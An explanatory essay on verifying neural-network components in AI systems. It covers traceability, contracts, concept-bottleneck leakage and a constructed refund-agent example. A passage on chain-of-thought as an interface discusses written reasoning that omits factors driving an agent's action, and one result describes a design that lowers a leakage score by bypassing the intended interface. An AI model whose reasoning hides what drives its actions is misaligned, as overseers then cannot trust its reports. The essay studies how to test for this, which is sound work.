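# Verifying that learned components meet specified interfaces in AI systems

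## Learned components, interfaces and the limits of ordinary code review

Engineers divide a large system into parts and write down what each part must deliver to the others. Verifying a part means showing that it delivers this. For software that people write line by line, verification is decades old and relies largely on reviewers comparing the code with the design. Many AI systems now contain neural networks, which give a reviewer almost nothing to read. A neural network is a mathematical function with anything from a few dozen to many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by fitting them to data. On a design diagram, a network looks like any other part, a box with an arrow going in and an arrow coming out.

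### Basic terms

A *component* is a part of a system that has its own job and that engineers can build, test or replace separately. A *learned component*, such as a network that sorts photographs of parcels into damaged and intact, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written code. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) defines the component to include not only the network but also the data pipeline, which turns incoming data into the network's inputs, and any later step that puts the output into the format the next component needs. This broader definition seems right, because a network trained on prices in euros will fail on prices in cents, and examining its weights would not show why.

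An *interface* is the boundary between two components, and it defines what may cross, in what form, and with what meaning. The meaning is easy to forget. If one component sends 3 April 2026 as 03/04/2026 and the next reads it as 4 March, the interface has failed even though the form was correct.

*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) defines a *specification* as a precise description of the expected behaviour, inputs and outputs of each component. For a sorting routine, it might be "return the same items in ascending order". Stoica and colleagues concede that most specifications, apart from formal ones written in mathematical notation, contain some ambiguity, so the contrast between ordinary and learned components is not absolute.

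A *contract* specifies a component at its interface. It consists of an *assumption*, which states the conditions that the component's inputs and surroundings should meet, and a *guarantee*, which states what the component must deliver whenever those conditions hold. For a square-root routine, the assumption might be that the input is not negative, and the guarantee that the square of the output is within a millionth of the input. If another component sends the routine −4, the sender is at fault.

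Assumptions are convenient, and people overuse them. Patel (2026) describes in *SoK* how this happens under the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A vendor can declare that the customer's own directory service handles logins, and the evaluators then assume that logins are secure instead of examining them. Each such declaration may be reasonable, but enough of them leave the evaluators with little to examine.

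*Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification, while *validation* checks whether it does what is actually needed. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, summarises verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" Suppose a shop specifies a refund function that pays back the full price of the goods. If the function does so, it passes verification. But if the shop also owed its customers the delivery charge, the specification was wrong, and the function fails validation although it contains no bug.

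### From requirement to code to test

The same hypothetical shop can illustrate a conventional review. Its system must never refund more than the customer paid. A programmer cannot implement that requirement as written because it does not specify what counts as "paid" after a discount or an earlier partial refund, so the engineers split it into specific steps. The software must look up the amount charged after discounts, subtract any refunds already made on the order, and reject every request above the remainder.

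Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe how engineers split high-level requirements into low-level requirements under the aviation software standard DO-178C. The low-level requirements must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them "without further information". Engineers develop the architecture alongside these requirements, since they can assign a smaller requirement to a part only once they have decided which parts there are and how they interface.

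Each low-level requirement then gets its piece of code, and a *trace link* records the connection. The simplest trace link, as Aravantinos and Diehl show it, is the requirement's number in a comment above the function. Tests are also linked to requirements. For an order of €80 with €30 already refunded, one test checks that a request for €50 is paid, and another checks that a request for €50.01 is rejected.

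Reviewers follow the links in both directions. According to NASA's *SWE-052*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, a reviewer who works down from the requirements finds those that nobody implemented or that nobody tested. Working up from the code, the reviewer finds "orphans", pieces of code with no requirement behind them. The team must then either justify them and add the missing requirement or conclude that the system does not need them. In the shop's software, an orphan might be three lines that switch off the refund limit for staff addresses, left over from a trial. The lines work perfectly, but a reviewer catches them by asking which requirement they serve.

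A trace link proves nothing by itself. Aravantinos and Diehl call it a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, useful mainly because it forces people to think about a justification. Later testing catches much of what the paperwork misses. In Patel's example, a vendor's security document lists twelve cipher suites (sets of encryption methods) for a device, but an evaluator who tries to connect with each one finds that only nine work. The evaluator can settle whether the claim is true because the list is finite and the device either supports each suite or doesn't.

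The refund limit has no such finite list, since a customer could request any amount, but two tests are nearly enough because the reviewer can also read the code. The code makes one comparison, between the request and the remainder, and the two tests exercise both outcomes. Reading the code therefore lets the reviewer extend the results from the two tested amounts to all the others, which the tests alone would not justify.

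### Where the chain breaks for a trained network

Now the shop wants software that reads customers' emails and records how much money each customer wants. One customer writes, "I paid 80 for the two mugs, one came in pieces, so half seems fair." A person sees at once that the answer is 40. No one could write low-level requirements from which a programmer could code the right answer for this email and all the others that customers will send.

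Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers turn to neural networks for functions they have not been able to break down into smaller ones, since they could program the smaller functions by hand. They had computer vision in mind, but the argument applies at least as well to reading emails. It does not apply to every network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a Collins Aerospace tool that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, in which a compact network replaces a computationally heavy algorithm. The engineers used the network to save computation, and they had a conventional method to compare it with.

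No weight in a learned component corresponds to a requirement, so the link from requirement to implementation is missing. Training adjusts the weights together to reduce the error over a whole set of examples. Each output depends on many weights, each of which also affects many other outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues list traceability among the hurdles to certification because people cannot interpret the weights, which limits direct links between requirements and implementation. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers can still trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but they typically cannot identify the element of the network that meets it.

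The loss of traceability is greater in the upward direction, from implementation to requirements. Suppose the email reader doubles the amount whenever a customer writes in capitals. In ordinary code, a reviewer could find the lines responsible and question them as an orphan, meaning code that no requirement calls for. A network has no particular place where the reviewer could find this behaviour. EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning in aviation lists ensuring the absence of such "unintended behaviour" as one of the main challenges for the regulator's guidance. Diagnosis is also harder. In the interviews behind *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), seven of 19 participants raised traceability, and interviewees described how hard it is to find the source of a missed performance target when a system mixes trained models with traditional code.

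A second problem arises before any tracing can begin, because nobody has written down the intended behaviour. In aviation, requirements are written as "shall" statements, but Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that a trained system's intended behaviour emerges implicitly from training. Breck, Cai and colleagues, engineers at Google, started from the same difficulty when they drew up 28 tests and monitoring needs for machine learning in production. Specific tests are hard to write for a model whose predictions are hard to specify in advance.

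Stoica and colleagues distinguish a *statement specification*, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a *solution specification*, which describes how to check a result. The two coincide for "solve x³ − x = 0", since anyone can put a proposed answer back into the equation. For the email reader, the statement specification is loose ("record what the customer is asking for"), and a clerk checks the result by reading the same email. This check is usable, but it covers only one email at a time, it costs money, and two clerks may disagree about the mugs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls the general problem the "specification bottleneck". Proofs, tests and monitoring all require written criteria, but the actual safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and unstated expectations.

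Reviewers must therefore rely on testing, but they cannot read a network as they would read code to work out what a few tests show about its wider behaviour. Software engineers usually measure how thorough their tests are by structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have exercised. This measure is informative for code with branches, because an unexercised branch is behaviour that no test has checked. A typical network runs the same multiplications and additions on every input, with different numbers. Every neuron therefore takes some part in every result, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can yield 100% coverage.

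The number of possible inputs adds to the difficulty. A small network with five numeric inputs, each with 100 possible values, has ten billion input combinations, so a million tests would cover one in ten thousand. An ordinary function with five such inputs has just as many combinations, but its reviewer can see from the code where the behaviour changes and put the tests there.

Bezzecchi and colleagues maintain that a network's outputs are statistically consistent with its training data and that similar inputs get consistent responses. Tests on inputs like those in actual use are therefore evidence of how often the network errs on such inputs. For this reason, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* requires test data to cover the defined operating scenarios and to be separate from the training data. But a low average error does not guarantee a correct output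 for any particular untested input, least of all one designed to cause a failure. Song and colleagues note that users still get AI systems to produce harmful text with prompts written for that purpose.

Reviewers ordinarily expect a conventional product to pass all its tests. Aravantinos and Diehl think it wrong to expect this of a network, because people use networks for functions that networks perform imperfectly. A requirement on a learned component, or on a system that contains one, therefore tends to specify a permitted failure rate.

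### A constructed example: the refund agent

Suppose the shop goes further and builds an AI agent, a system in which a model selects actions and software carries them out. Xu (2026) surveys such designs in *AI Agent Systems* and finds a common pattern in which a model proposes an action, usually as a call to a tool with a fixed input format, and the tool runs only after a check approves the proposal. Xu classes payments as high-risk, irreversible operations, which need more checking than a harmless query. The shop's agent is an invented example, kept small deliberately, with four components.

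| Component | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | a language model (a network trained on text) | turns an email into a record of order number, amount and reason |
| Planner | a language model | chooses which tools to call, and with what values |
| Fraud scorer | a small network with five numeric inputs | gives a score for how suspicious a request is |
| Payment tool | ordinary code | pays the refund |

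The reader should turn the email about the mugs into a record with the order number, the amount 40 and the reason "one item broken". The planner considers the record and the fraud score and, if it finds no problem, calls the payment tool with that order and amount. Three of the four components are learned, so the conventional review described above works only for the payment tool.

The system requirement is that at most 5 emails in 1,000 lead to a wrong refund. A refund is wrong if the money goes to the wrong order, the amount is wrong, or the shop's policy did not allow a refund at all. With 10,000 emails a month, the shop accepts up to 50 wrong refunds. Validation cannot wait until the end, because an agent that refused every claim would never pay a wrong refund and would therefore meet the requirement. A real shop would also limit wrongly refused claims, but the example leaves this out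 to keep the arithmetic short.

Stoica and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about whether a ticket qualified for a refund, and the airline eventually had to honour the mistaken policy. To prevent such errors, they suggest specifying the policies and verifying the chatbot's answers against them.

### Three separate questions

Someone who has to approve the refund agent faces three questions, and an answer to one of them does not answer the others.

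A part that appears in the design may not exist in the trained system. The reader is easy to check, because it passes its record to the planner as a message that anyone can store and inspect. But suppose that the shop's diagram also shows a box inside the planner labelled "policy check", which compares the reason for the refund with the shop's rules. No message goes in or out of that box. It is an *internal role*, a function that the design assigns to something inside a single network. The planner might really compare the reason with the rules, or it might approve any request that mentions damage. Both methods give the same result on most emails, but if the planner uses the second, the policy check exists only on the diagram.

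The fraud scorer is a file of weights, and anyone can see that it has five inputs and one output. It may still violate its contract by giving a low score to a request that any clerk would find suspicious.

Components that each meet their contract may not together meet the system requirement. Suppose that the reader makes a mistake on 3 emails in 1,000 and the planner on another 3, and that each mistake leads to a wrong refund. Each rate is below the shop's allowance of 5 in 1,000, but the agent gets 6 in 1,000 wrong. The shop therefore has to divide the allowance among the components, and it may have to change the division after seeing the test results. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* allows for this by deriving component requirements from the system and returning test results to the system's designers, especially when they have asked for something unrealistic.

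*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, attributes much of the difficulty of full verification to treating the system as a monolith and demanding a proof for all possible environments. It divides the system into components, ranging from fully readable code to black boxes, with clear interfaces between them, and bounds the probability that each contract holds. This approach depends on the contracts being compatible. Suppose a shop uses one component, the reader, to extract an amount from each customer's email and another, the planner, to arrange payment. If the reader guarantees the amount the customer requests, but the planner assumes it receives the amount the shop owes, both can meet their contracts on every email and the shop can still pay the wrong amount.

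## Deciding whether a designed component exists in the trained system

A contract is useful only if something in the trained system can meet or break it. If the planner's policy check exists only on the diagram, a reviewer who tries to test it is testing the whole planner. It makes sense to check whether each component on the diagram exists in the trained system before anyone writes a contract.

### Four questions for each box

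1. Does the box have its own parameters or its own call? Separate weights count, and so does a separate call to a shared model. One language model can fill both the reader's box and the planner's if the software calls it twice with different instructions.
2. Can anyone record what crosses its boundary? A stored message will do, whether it is an email, a record or a list of numbers.
3. Does all the relevant information cross there? If the next component can get the same information by another route, it may make no use of the message.
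4. Does anything besides the training loss fix the meaning of the message? The training loss is the number that training tries to reduce. If nothing else shapes the message, training can produce any code that happens to reduce the loss. A database, a set of human labels or a piece of ordinary code that reads the message can pin the meaning down.

A box with four yeses is *checkable at its interface*, because a reviewer can collect its messages and compare them with a contract.

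If either of the first two answers is no, there is no message to compare, and the box is at best an internal role. A behavioural test can show whether anything in the system fills that role. The reviewer changes only what the box should respond to. If the system's output never changes, the box is *without counterpart* in the trained system. If the output changes as the design predicts, something inside the network performs the box's function, although the test does not show which part. Locating that part takes other methods, such as interchange interventions, which replace an internal state computed on one input with the state computed on another.

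If the answer to the third or fourth question is no, anyone can still store the message, but a reviewer can conclude less from it than the diagram suggests. Engineers can sometimes fix this by closing the second route or by giving the message a fixed meaning. Until they do, the reviewer should treat the box in the diagram as an internal role.

### The boxes of the refund agent

| Box | Own weights or call? | Recordable? | Does everything cross there? | Meaning fixed from outside? | Outcome |
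|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | yes | yes, the record | only if the planner does not also see the email | yes, a clerk can compare the record with the email | checkable at its interface, on that condition |
| Fraud scorer | yes | yes, five numbers in and one out | yes | yes, by confirmed cases of fraud | checkable at its interface |
| Planner | yes | yes, the tool call | yes, if nothing else can start a payment | yes, by the payment tool's code | checkable at its interface |
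| Policy check | no | no | no message | no message | internal role or without counterpart |

The condition on the reader is easy to break. A developer might add the customer's original email to the planner's input to give it more context. The reader would still produce a record, and a clerk could still check it, but the planner might now take the amount from the email. Tests of the reader would then be weak evidence of which refunds the shop pays.

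For the policy check, suppose the shop refunds mugs that arrive broken but not mugs the customer breaks. The reviewer prepares pairs of records that differ only in the reason, "arrived broken" in one and "broke when I dropped it" in the other. If the planner refunds both in every pair, it has no counterpart to the policy check, at least for this rule. If it refunds only the first, some part of it responds to the difference. That part may only be reacting to the word "dropped", so the pairs need varied wording.

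The engineers could also run the policy check as a separate call, with its own prompt, that returns "allowed" or "refused". The payment code would run only after "allowed". The check would then be a component they could test directly, instead of a role inside the model.

### What MuZero's world model contains

A box can have its own weights and a recordable message and still fail the fourth question. MuZero, a game-playing algorithm that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, is a well-studied example. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its parts, whose names suggest a conventional design:

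- The *representation function* turns the current state of the game into a list of numbers, the latent state.
- The *dynamics function* takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward.
- The *prediction function* takes a latent state and returns a policy, which gives each action a probability, and a value, which estimates the total future reward.

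A search procedure uses these functions to try out sequences of actions before the program makes a real move. The representation and dynamics functions together form the "world model".

Training adjusts all the parts jointly to reduce one loss. For each of several simulated steps, the loss compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted policy with the search's choices, and the predicted value with a target built from later rewards and further search. It never compares the predicted latent state with the game's actual next state. A reviewer can record the latent state, but has no specification of which of its numbers should represent the ball's position.

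He and colleagues tested the model on the rewards and values it was trained to predict. They trained 30 agents in Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 in Lunar Lander and 20 in the Atari game Breakout. The true value of a sequence of actions is v = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The model estimates v from its predicted rewards, and the error is the absolute difference between this estimate and the true value.

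They began with the policy that had gathered the training data. The errors were close to zero for short sequences but grew steadily as the sequences became longer, although the longest had only 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same lengths as in training.

They then ranked every possible sequence of a fixed length, eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, by how likely the current policy was to choose it. The error was larger for less likely sequences in all three games and throughout training. They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from a different stage. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about later and better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies'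 rewards to differ much.

He and colleagues ran the search without the learned policy to guide it and estimated values by random play inside the model. Planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole, it worked to some degree but did much worse than the same search with the game's true rules. The learned policy normally keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. In contract terms, the world model has an unwritten precondition that the planner will evaluate only actions the current policy would probably take. An engineer who treated the two as separate components and swapped in a better planner could violate that precondition without changing the model.

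A defender of MuZero can reply that only the label "world model" is wrong, because its designers trained the model to support value estimates and never to predict states. A model that ignores irrelevant details of a game may be better for it. I think this answers the complaint that the latent states do not match real ones, but it does not explain the errors He and colleagues found in the values, which grew with the length of the sequence even for the policy that had supplied the data. An accurate label would be something like "short-range reward predictor for the current policy". That component can be checked at its interface, whereas no one has shown that the trained system contains a general simulator of the game. The result covers one algorithm in three simple, deterministic games, and He and colleagues warn against extending it to methods with other training losses.

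### Parts that training does not keep apart

MuZero's designers named its parts, but joint training does not guarantee that each part learns the job it is named for. Glasmachers (2017) made this point about networks in general in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*. When engineers divide a problem into modules but train the whole system on one loss, the training procedure does not enforce the division.

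Glasmachers's main example is a small robot that must choose five moves in advance on a grid with 24 reachable states. One module, the world model, learns what each move does. Another, the action selector, uses the world model's predictions to learn which moves to choose. When Glasmachers trained both together, the robot learned the task in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, it learned to keep turning on the spot, which avoids penalties but never reaches the goal.

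Each module learned without trouble when trained alone, but they failed when trained together because each depended on the other. A poor world model leads the action selector to choose badly, and a robot that only turns never visits the parts of the grid that the world model needs to learn about.

These are toy tasks, which Glasmachers calls somewhat contrived. MuZero's success shows that joint training can produce a strong player, so the 53 failures can't be used to estimate how often larger systems break down. They do show that the cause of a failure can be hard to diagnose. A reviewer who saw only the finished robot might blame the action selector for its useless turning, although the cause was how the two modules had learned from each other. Glasmachers suggests training the world model first, on random moves, and then the action selector. The reviewer can then also test the finished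 world model before anything depends on it.

### Predicting what follows an action and what the action causes

A reviewer testing a world model needs to know what the term implies. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, found that researchers in different fields use it for different things. People who work on video may judge a world model by how realistic its images look, while people who train agents ask whether it improves the agents' decisions. The survey proposes three conditions for a model that an agent can use to simulate several steps ahead. Its predictions must stay usable over many steps, change sensibly when the action changes, and respect the rules of the domain. A model can meet one of these conditions and fail the other two.

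The condition about actions is the easiest to overlook, because a model can fail it and still score well on recorded data. Suppose the shop's planner uses a world model to predict whether a customer will complain if the shop refuses a refund. The training data come from past decisions by clerks, who mainly refused people they suspected of lying. Those people seldom complained, and the records do not include the clerks' suspicions. The model learns that refusals rarely lead to complaints, a prediction that is accurate for the clerks' refusals but fails when the planner starts refusing honest customers.

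*Observational accuracy* measures how well a model predicts the recorded results of actions. *Interventional accuracy* measures how well it predicts the results of actions the agent itself chooses. Song and Cai (2027) prove in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that the two can differ however much recorded data the model has. In their simplest case, a hidden factor influences both the action and its result. The model's average squared error under intervention is then at least γ²‖Vμ‖², where γ (unrelated to MuZero's discount) is the strength of the hidden factor, V describes how the factor enters the result, and μ is the difference in the factor's average between the recorded cases and those in which the agent chooses the action. More records of the same kind do not reduce any of these quantities.

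In a synthetic test, Song and Cai raised γ from 0 to 1. The mean squared error of a model trained on recorded sequences rose from 0.043 to 16.309, while the error of a model given the true causal structure stayed near 0.040. The comparison favours the causal model, since they built the data around a hidden factor and supplied the correct structure, but it shows how large the gap between the two errors can become.

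Song and Cai's experiments with language-model agents gave less clear results. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers using software tools, the agent completed 33.33% of tasks with a sequence-based world model and 38.10% without a world model. It completed 52.38% with the true causal structure and 54.86% with their full method, which also checks proposed actions against the structure. They advise readers to treat such figures as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings. Still, the agent did better without the sequence-based world model, which is a reason not to assume that a component helps just because it is part of the design.

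For the refund agent, the shop cannot test the prediction using old records. It would have to refuse some refunds more or less at random, under supervision, and compare the complaints with the prediction.

### World models written as programs

Engineers can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the world model written as code. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) built an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games that come without rules or instructions. A language model plays the game and can write a Python program expressing its current theory of how the game works. The program must have four functions: *init_state* builds a starting state from the first picture, *transition* updates the state after an action, *render* draws what the player should then see, and *outcome* reports whether the level continues, is complete or has been lost.

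Each function has an interface that ordinary software can test. Tycho replays the recorded moves through the program and compares every predicted cell of the grid with the real one. The program may leave a cell blank where it has no basis for a prediction, and Tycho reports how much of the grid the predictions cover. It checks outcomes separately because a program can predict every movement correctly and still represent the goal incorrectly. A reviewer who finds a wrong prediction can read the function that produced it, which is impossible with MuZero's latent state.

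Lehmann and colleagues compared several ways of maintaining the program on 25 public games. When the playing model decided whether to request a new or repaired program, it scored 88.49 on a scale that rewards completing levels in few moves. When failed checks triggered repairs automatically, the programs reproduced the games much more accurately, but the score was 83.07. They ran each method only once, so the difference in scores may be partly due to chance. Still, the result fits their view that an accurate simulator is of limited use if the player consults it at the wrong time or has misunderstood the objective.

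The method suits discrete games with exact rules. It would also suit the shop's refund policy, which someone could write as code, but not the reading of customers' emails. In Tycho, a language model still decides whether to consult the program, so the reviewer must again judge that step by the model's behaviour.

### Forcing named values into a network

When code is unsuitable, engineers can require part of a network to represent concepts that people have named. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this with ordinary image networks by resizing one layer to have one neuron for each concept. The concepts included bone spurs and joint narrowing for knee x-rays, and wing colour and beak shape for photographs of birds. People had labelled the training images with these concepts as well as with the final answer.

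The first part of the network, g, maps an image x to the concepts. The second part, f, maps the concepts to the answer, so the output is f(g(x)) and the image can affect the answer only through the concepts. A doctor who sees that the network has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct the bone spur value and get a new answer.

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In *independent* training, f learns from the true concept labels and g learns to predict them. In *sequential* training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions. In *joint* training, both learn at once by minimizing a weighted sum of the answer error and the concept error.

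The forced interface reduced accuracy on the birds. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the test photographs, compared with 19.9% for joint training, 24.3% for sequential and 24.0% for independent. The interface did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the joint and sequential versions did slightly better than the ordinary network. A likely reason is that radiologists use the same concepts to assign the severity grade that the network must predict, so the named layer keeps most of the useful information. Bird species may differ in ways that the 112 chosen attributes do not capture.

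Joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy because it could adjust the concepts to suit the task. The same adjustment can make a named value represent something other than its name. Margeloiu and colleagues found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) that neither joint nor sequential training met the goals Koh and colleagues set, and that the concepts did not seem to correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

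Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how the named values can carry extra information even when g is trained without reference to the final task. Their network had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so a network that relied on their meaning could only guess, with 50% accuracy, but theirs reached 69%.

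This happens because g passes on a probability rather than a yes or no. An image of a 9 may get a slightly higher probability of being a 4 than an image of a 0 does. These small differences reveal roughly what the image looks like, and f learns to use them. Researchers call this *leakage*. In the notation of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a concept leaks information about the task when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's version of it, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

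*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage more simply, as accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow. By that measure, the digit network leaked 19 percentage points. The paper also notes that when a person corrects a leaking concept, the correction removes the extra information and can make the final answer worse. A reviewer might take this as evidence that the person was wrong.

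One remedy is to round each concept value to yes or no before passing it on. Researchers disagree about how well this works. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that such "hard" concepts cannot leak by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a surprising amount about the digit images, and concluded that leakage might always be an issue. Rounding limits the information in each value, but many rounded values together can still carry a good deal.

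Later work reduces leakage without eliminating it. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a leakage penalty to the training loss and makes other changes. Its measure of task leakage fell from 0.208 to 0.145, and the error on the concepts fell by about half.

Low leakage scores also need checking, because a model can get one by bypassing the interface. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with a single training run each, and one scored 0.0017 for leakage, against 0.0523 for the standard design. The low-scoring design leaked so little because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, which is the failure that the third question is meant to detect.

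The shop's reader can leak too. If its record includes a free-text reason, the reader might write "item broken, customer very upset", and the planner might pay more readily because of the last three words. A fixed list of reasons would prevent this, but it would also drop any unusual circumstance it does not cover. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues generally for tolerating some leakage, because forcing everything through an incomplete set of concepts can substantially reduce accuracy. For a system that pays out money, I would accept the fixed list and send the unusual cases to a clerk.

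### Written reasoning as an interface

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a designer may want to treat this *chain of thought* as the interface between deciding and acting. For example, the planner might write, "The mugs arrived broken, the policy covers this, so pay €40", and then call the payment tool. Because anyone can record and read that text, the designer may be tempted to accept it as the missing policy check.

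Whether it should have that status depends partly on how the software runs the model. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) distinguishes explicit planning, in which the system sets out a multi-step plan and then executes it, from implicit planning, in which the model chooses each step as it goes or writes and carries out a plan in a single run. In a single run, the model doesn't produce the reasoning in a separate call. The third answer is also no, because the model still has the customer's record in its input when it produces the tool call and can base the action on that record without using the written reasoning.

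Koh and colleagues describe the same problem for image networks. If a network computes the concepts and the answer in parallel from the image, changing a concept has no effect on the answer. If the answer depends on both the concepts and the image, changing a concept may have some effect, but nobody can separate that effect from the image's direct contribution. Written reasoning could relate to the action in either way, and a reviewer cannot tell which by reading it.

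Editing the text is more informative. The reviewer stops the planner after it has written its reasoning, replaces "the policy covers this" with "the policy does not cover this", and lets the model continue. If the planner then refuses the refund in 190 of 200 such trials, the text clearly influences the action. If it refuses in only 20, the model probably makes most of its decisions some other way. But if the planner's input includes the shop's policy, the model may have ignored the edited sentence because it contradicted the policy. The reviewer should therefore also edit statements about points the input does not cover.

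Even 190 refusals would not prove that the text is complete. To test for omissions, the reviewer can add a detail that should not matter, such as a note that the customer spends a lot at the shop. If the planner approves more refunds but its reasoning never mentions the spending, the text has left out something that affected the decision.

Upreti and colleagues propose a related test for planning as a whole. The tester inserts different kinds of error into the results that tools return. An agent that plans should change its approach according to the error, so an agent that repeats the same failed call shows little sign of planning. They propose this as a measurement method and leave the benchmark to future work.

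The engineers can make the written plan a real interface by splitting the work into two calls. The first receives the record and writes the plan. The second receives only the plan and produces the tool call. A clerk can then check each plan against the shop's policy, and the second call has no other source for the amount. The second call loses whatever the plan omits, which is the same drawback Koh and colleagues had with the birds. The plan's wording can also carry information that a clerk wouldn't notice, especially if the engineers train the two calls together, so they should train them separately or restrict the plan to a fixed form.

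## Writing a contract for a learned component

Once a reviewer has established that a component can be checked at its interface, engineers can specify what it must provide to the components connected to it. They usually write this contract as a pair, C = (A, G), where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. A *behaviour* is one run of the component, including its input, its output and anything else that happens at the interface. A behaviour satisfies the contract when A implies G, so it breaches the contract only if A holds and G fails.

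*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) extends this to a whole component M with the condition ⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ Ā, where ⟦M⟧ is the set of all behaviours M can produce and Ā is the set in which the assumption fails. In one example, an agent relies on a separate policy service. The contract assumes that the service supplies valid authorisation information and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service sends the wrong limit and the agent keeps to it, a customer may get too much money, but the agent has not broken its contract. The fault is in the service, so retraining the agent would not fix it.

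A component doesn't have to keep its guarantee when the contract's assumption is broken, because nobody can design a part that works on every possible input. But this means that any component satisfies a contract whose assumption is never true, which makes such a contract worthless. Xiao and colleagues therefore check that each contract is *compatible*, meaning that some environment could meet the assumption, and *consistent*, meaning that some component could satisfy the contract. These checks catch contradictions, but a useless contract can still pass both. For example, if the assumption holds for only one email in a hundred, the contract guarantees the shop nothing about the other 99.

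Xiao and colleagues also distinguish an assumption from a trigger, which is an event inside the guarantee that creates a duty. In "Whenever a customer requests a refund, the agent checks the policy first", the request is the trigger. If an engineer instead made "a customer requests a refund" the assumption, the agent would have no duties in a run without a request, so it could pay out money nobody had asked for and still satisfy the contract.

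### What the contract has to cover

The simplest part of the contract specifies types and ranges. The reader's record might contain an eight-digit order number, an amount in whole euro cents between 1 and 500,000, and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary code can check all of this. But for the customer who wants half of €80 back, a record with 8,000 cents passes the check, as does one with the correct 4,000.

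The contract therefore needs conditions on meaning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that an interface define its vocabulary and units, how long information stays valid, and how the component reports what it does not know. In the reader's contract, "amount" could mean the sum the customer requests, whether or not the shop owes it, as long as the planner's assumption uses the same definition.

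Someone also has to decide whether a record is right. In the example, two clerks read the email separately, and a record is wrong if any field differs from the answer they agree on. If they disagree, the right output is "unclear". *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which describes a method for specifying and maintaining company agents, also has at least two experts label a sample independently. In Song's view, persistent disagreement usually means a rule is ambiguous and should go back to the people who wrote the contract.

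The next part of the contract is the operating domain, which for the email reader might be English emails from customers about a single order. Schuler, in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, distinguishes conditions that software can check directly, such as a timestamp, from those that need statistical tests or past records. Software can check the language of each email directly, but it has to compare this month's emails with last month's to detect that customers are writing about different things, perhaps because the shop has started selling furniture.

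When a condition is easy to check, engineers can move it from the contract's assumptions to its guarantees. For example, a contract that assumes emails are in English allows the component to return a made-up record for an email in Finnish. The engineers can instead require it to return "unclear" for any email in another language.

A permitted failure rate needs a unit and a population. For the reader, the unit is one email and the population is the emails in its operating domain, so the guarantee is P(wrong record | A) ≤ 0.001. Without the condition on A, emails outside the domain would count as successes. If only 1% of the shop's emails are in English and the reader gets a tenth of those wrong, "A implies G" is true for 999 emails in 1,000, although the reader fails on 100 in 1,000 of the emails it is supposed to handle.

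The contract should also specify how confident the shop must be, from the test results, that the component meets the failure-rate limit. With a 95% requirement, a component whose true failure rate is above the limit should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This requirement determines how many emails the test needs.

A component also needs a way to signal uncertainty, and a limit on how often it may do so. Without the limit, the reader could meet its guarantee by returning "unclear" for every email. The shop might allow this answer for up to 50 emails in 1,000. Song distinguishes three responses that "unclear" can cover. An agent *abstains* when evidence is missing, *escalates* when an accountable person should decide, and *clarifies* when the request itself is ambiguous.

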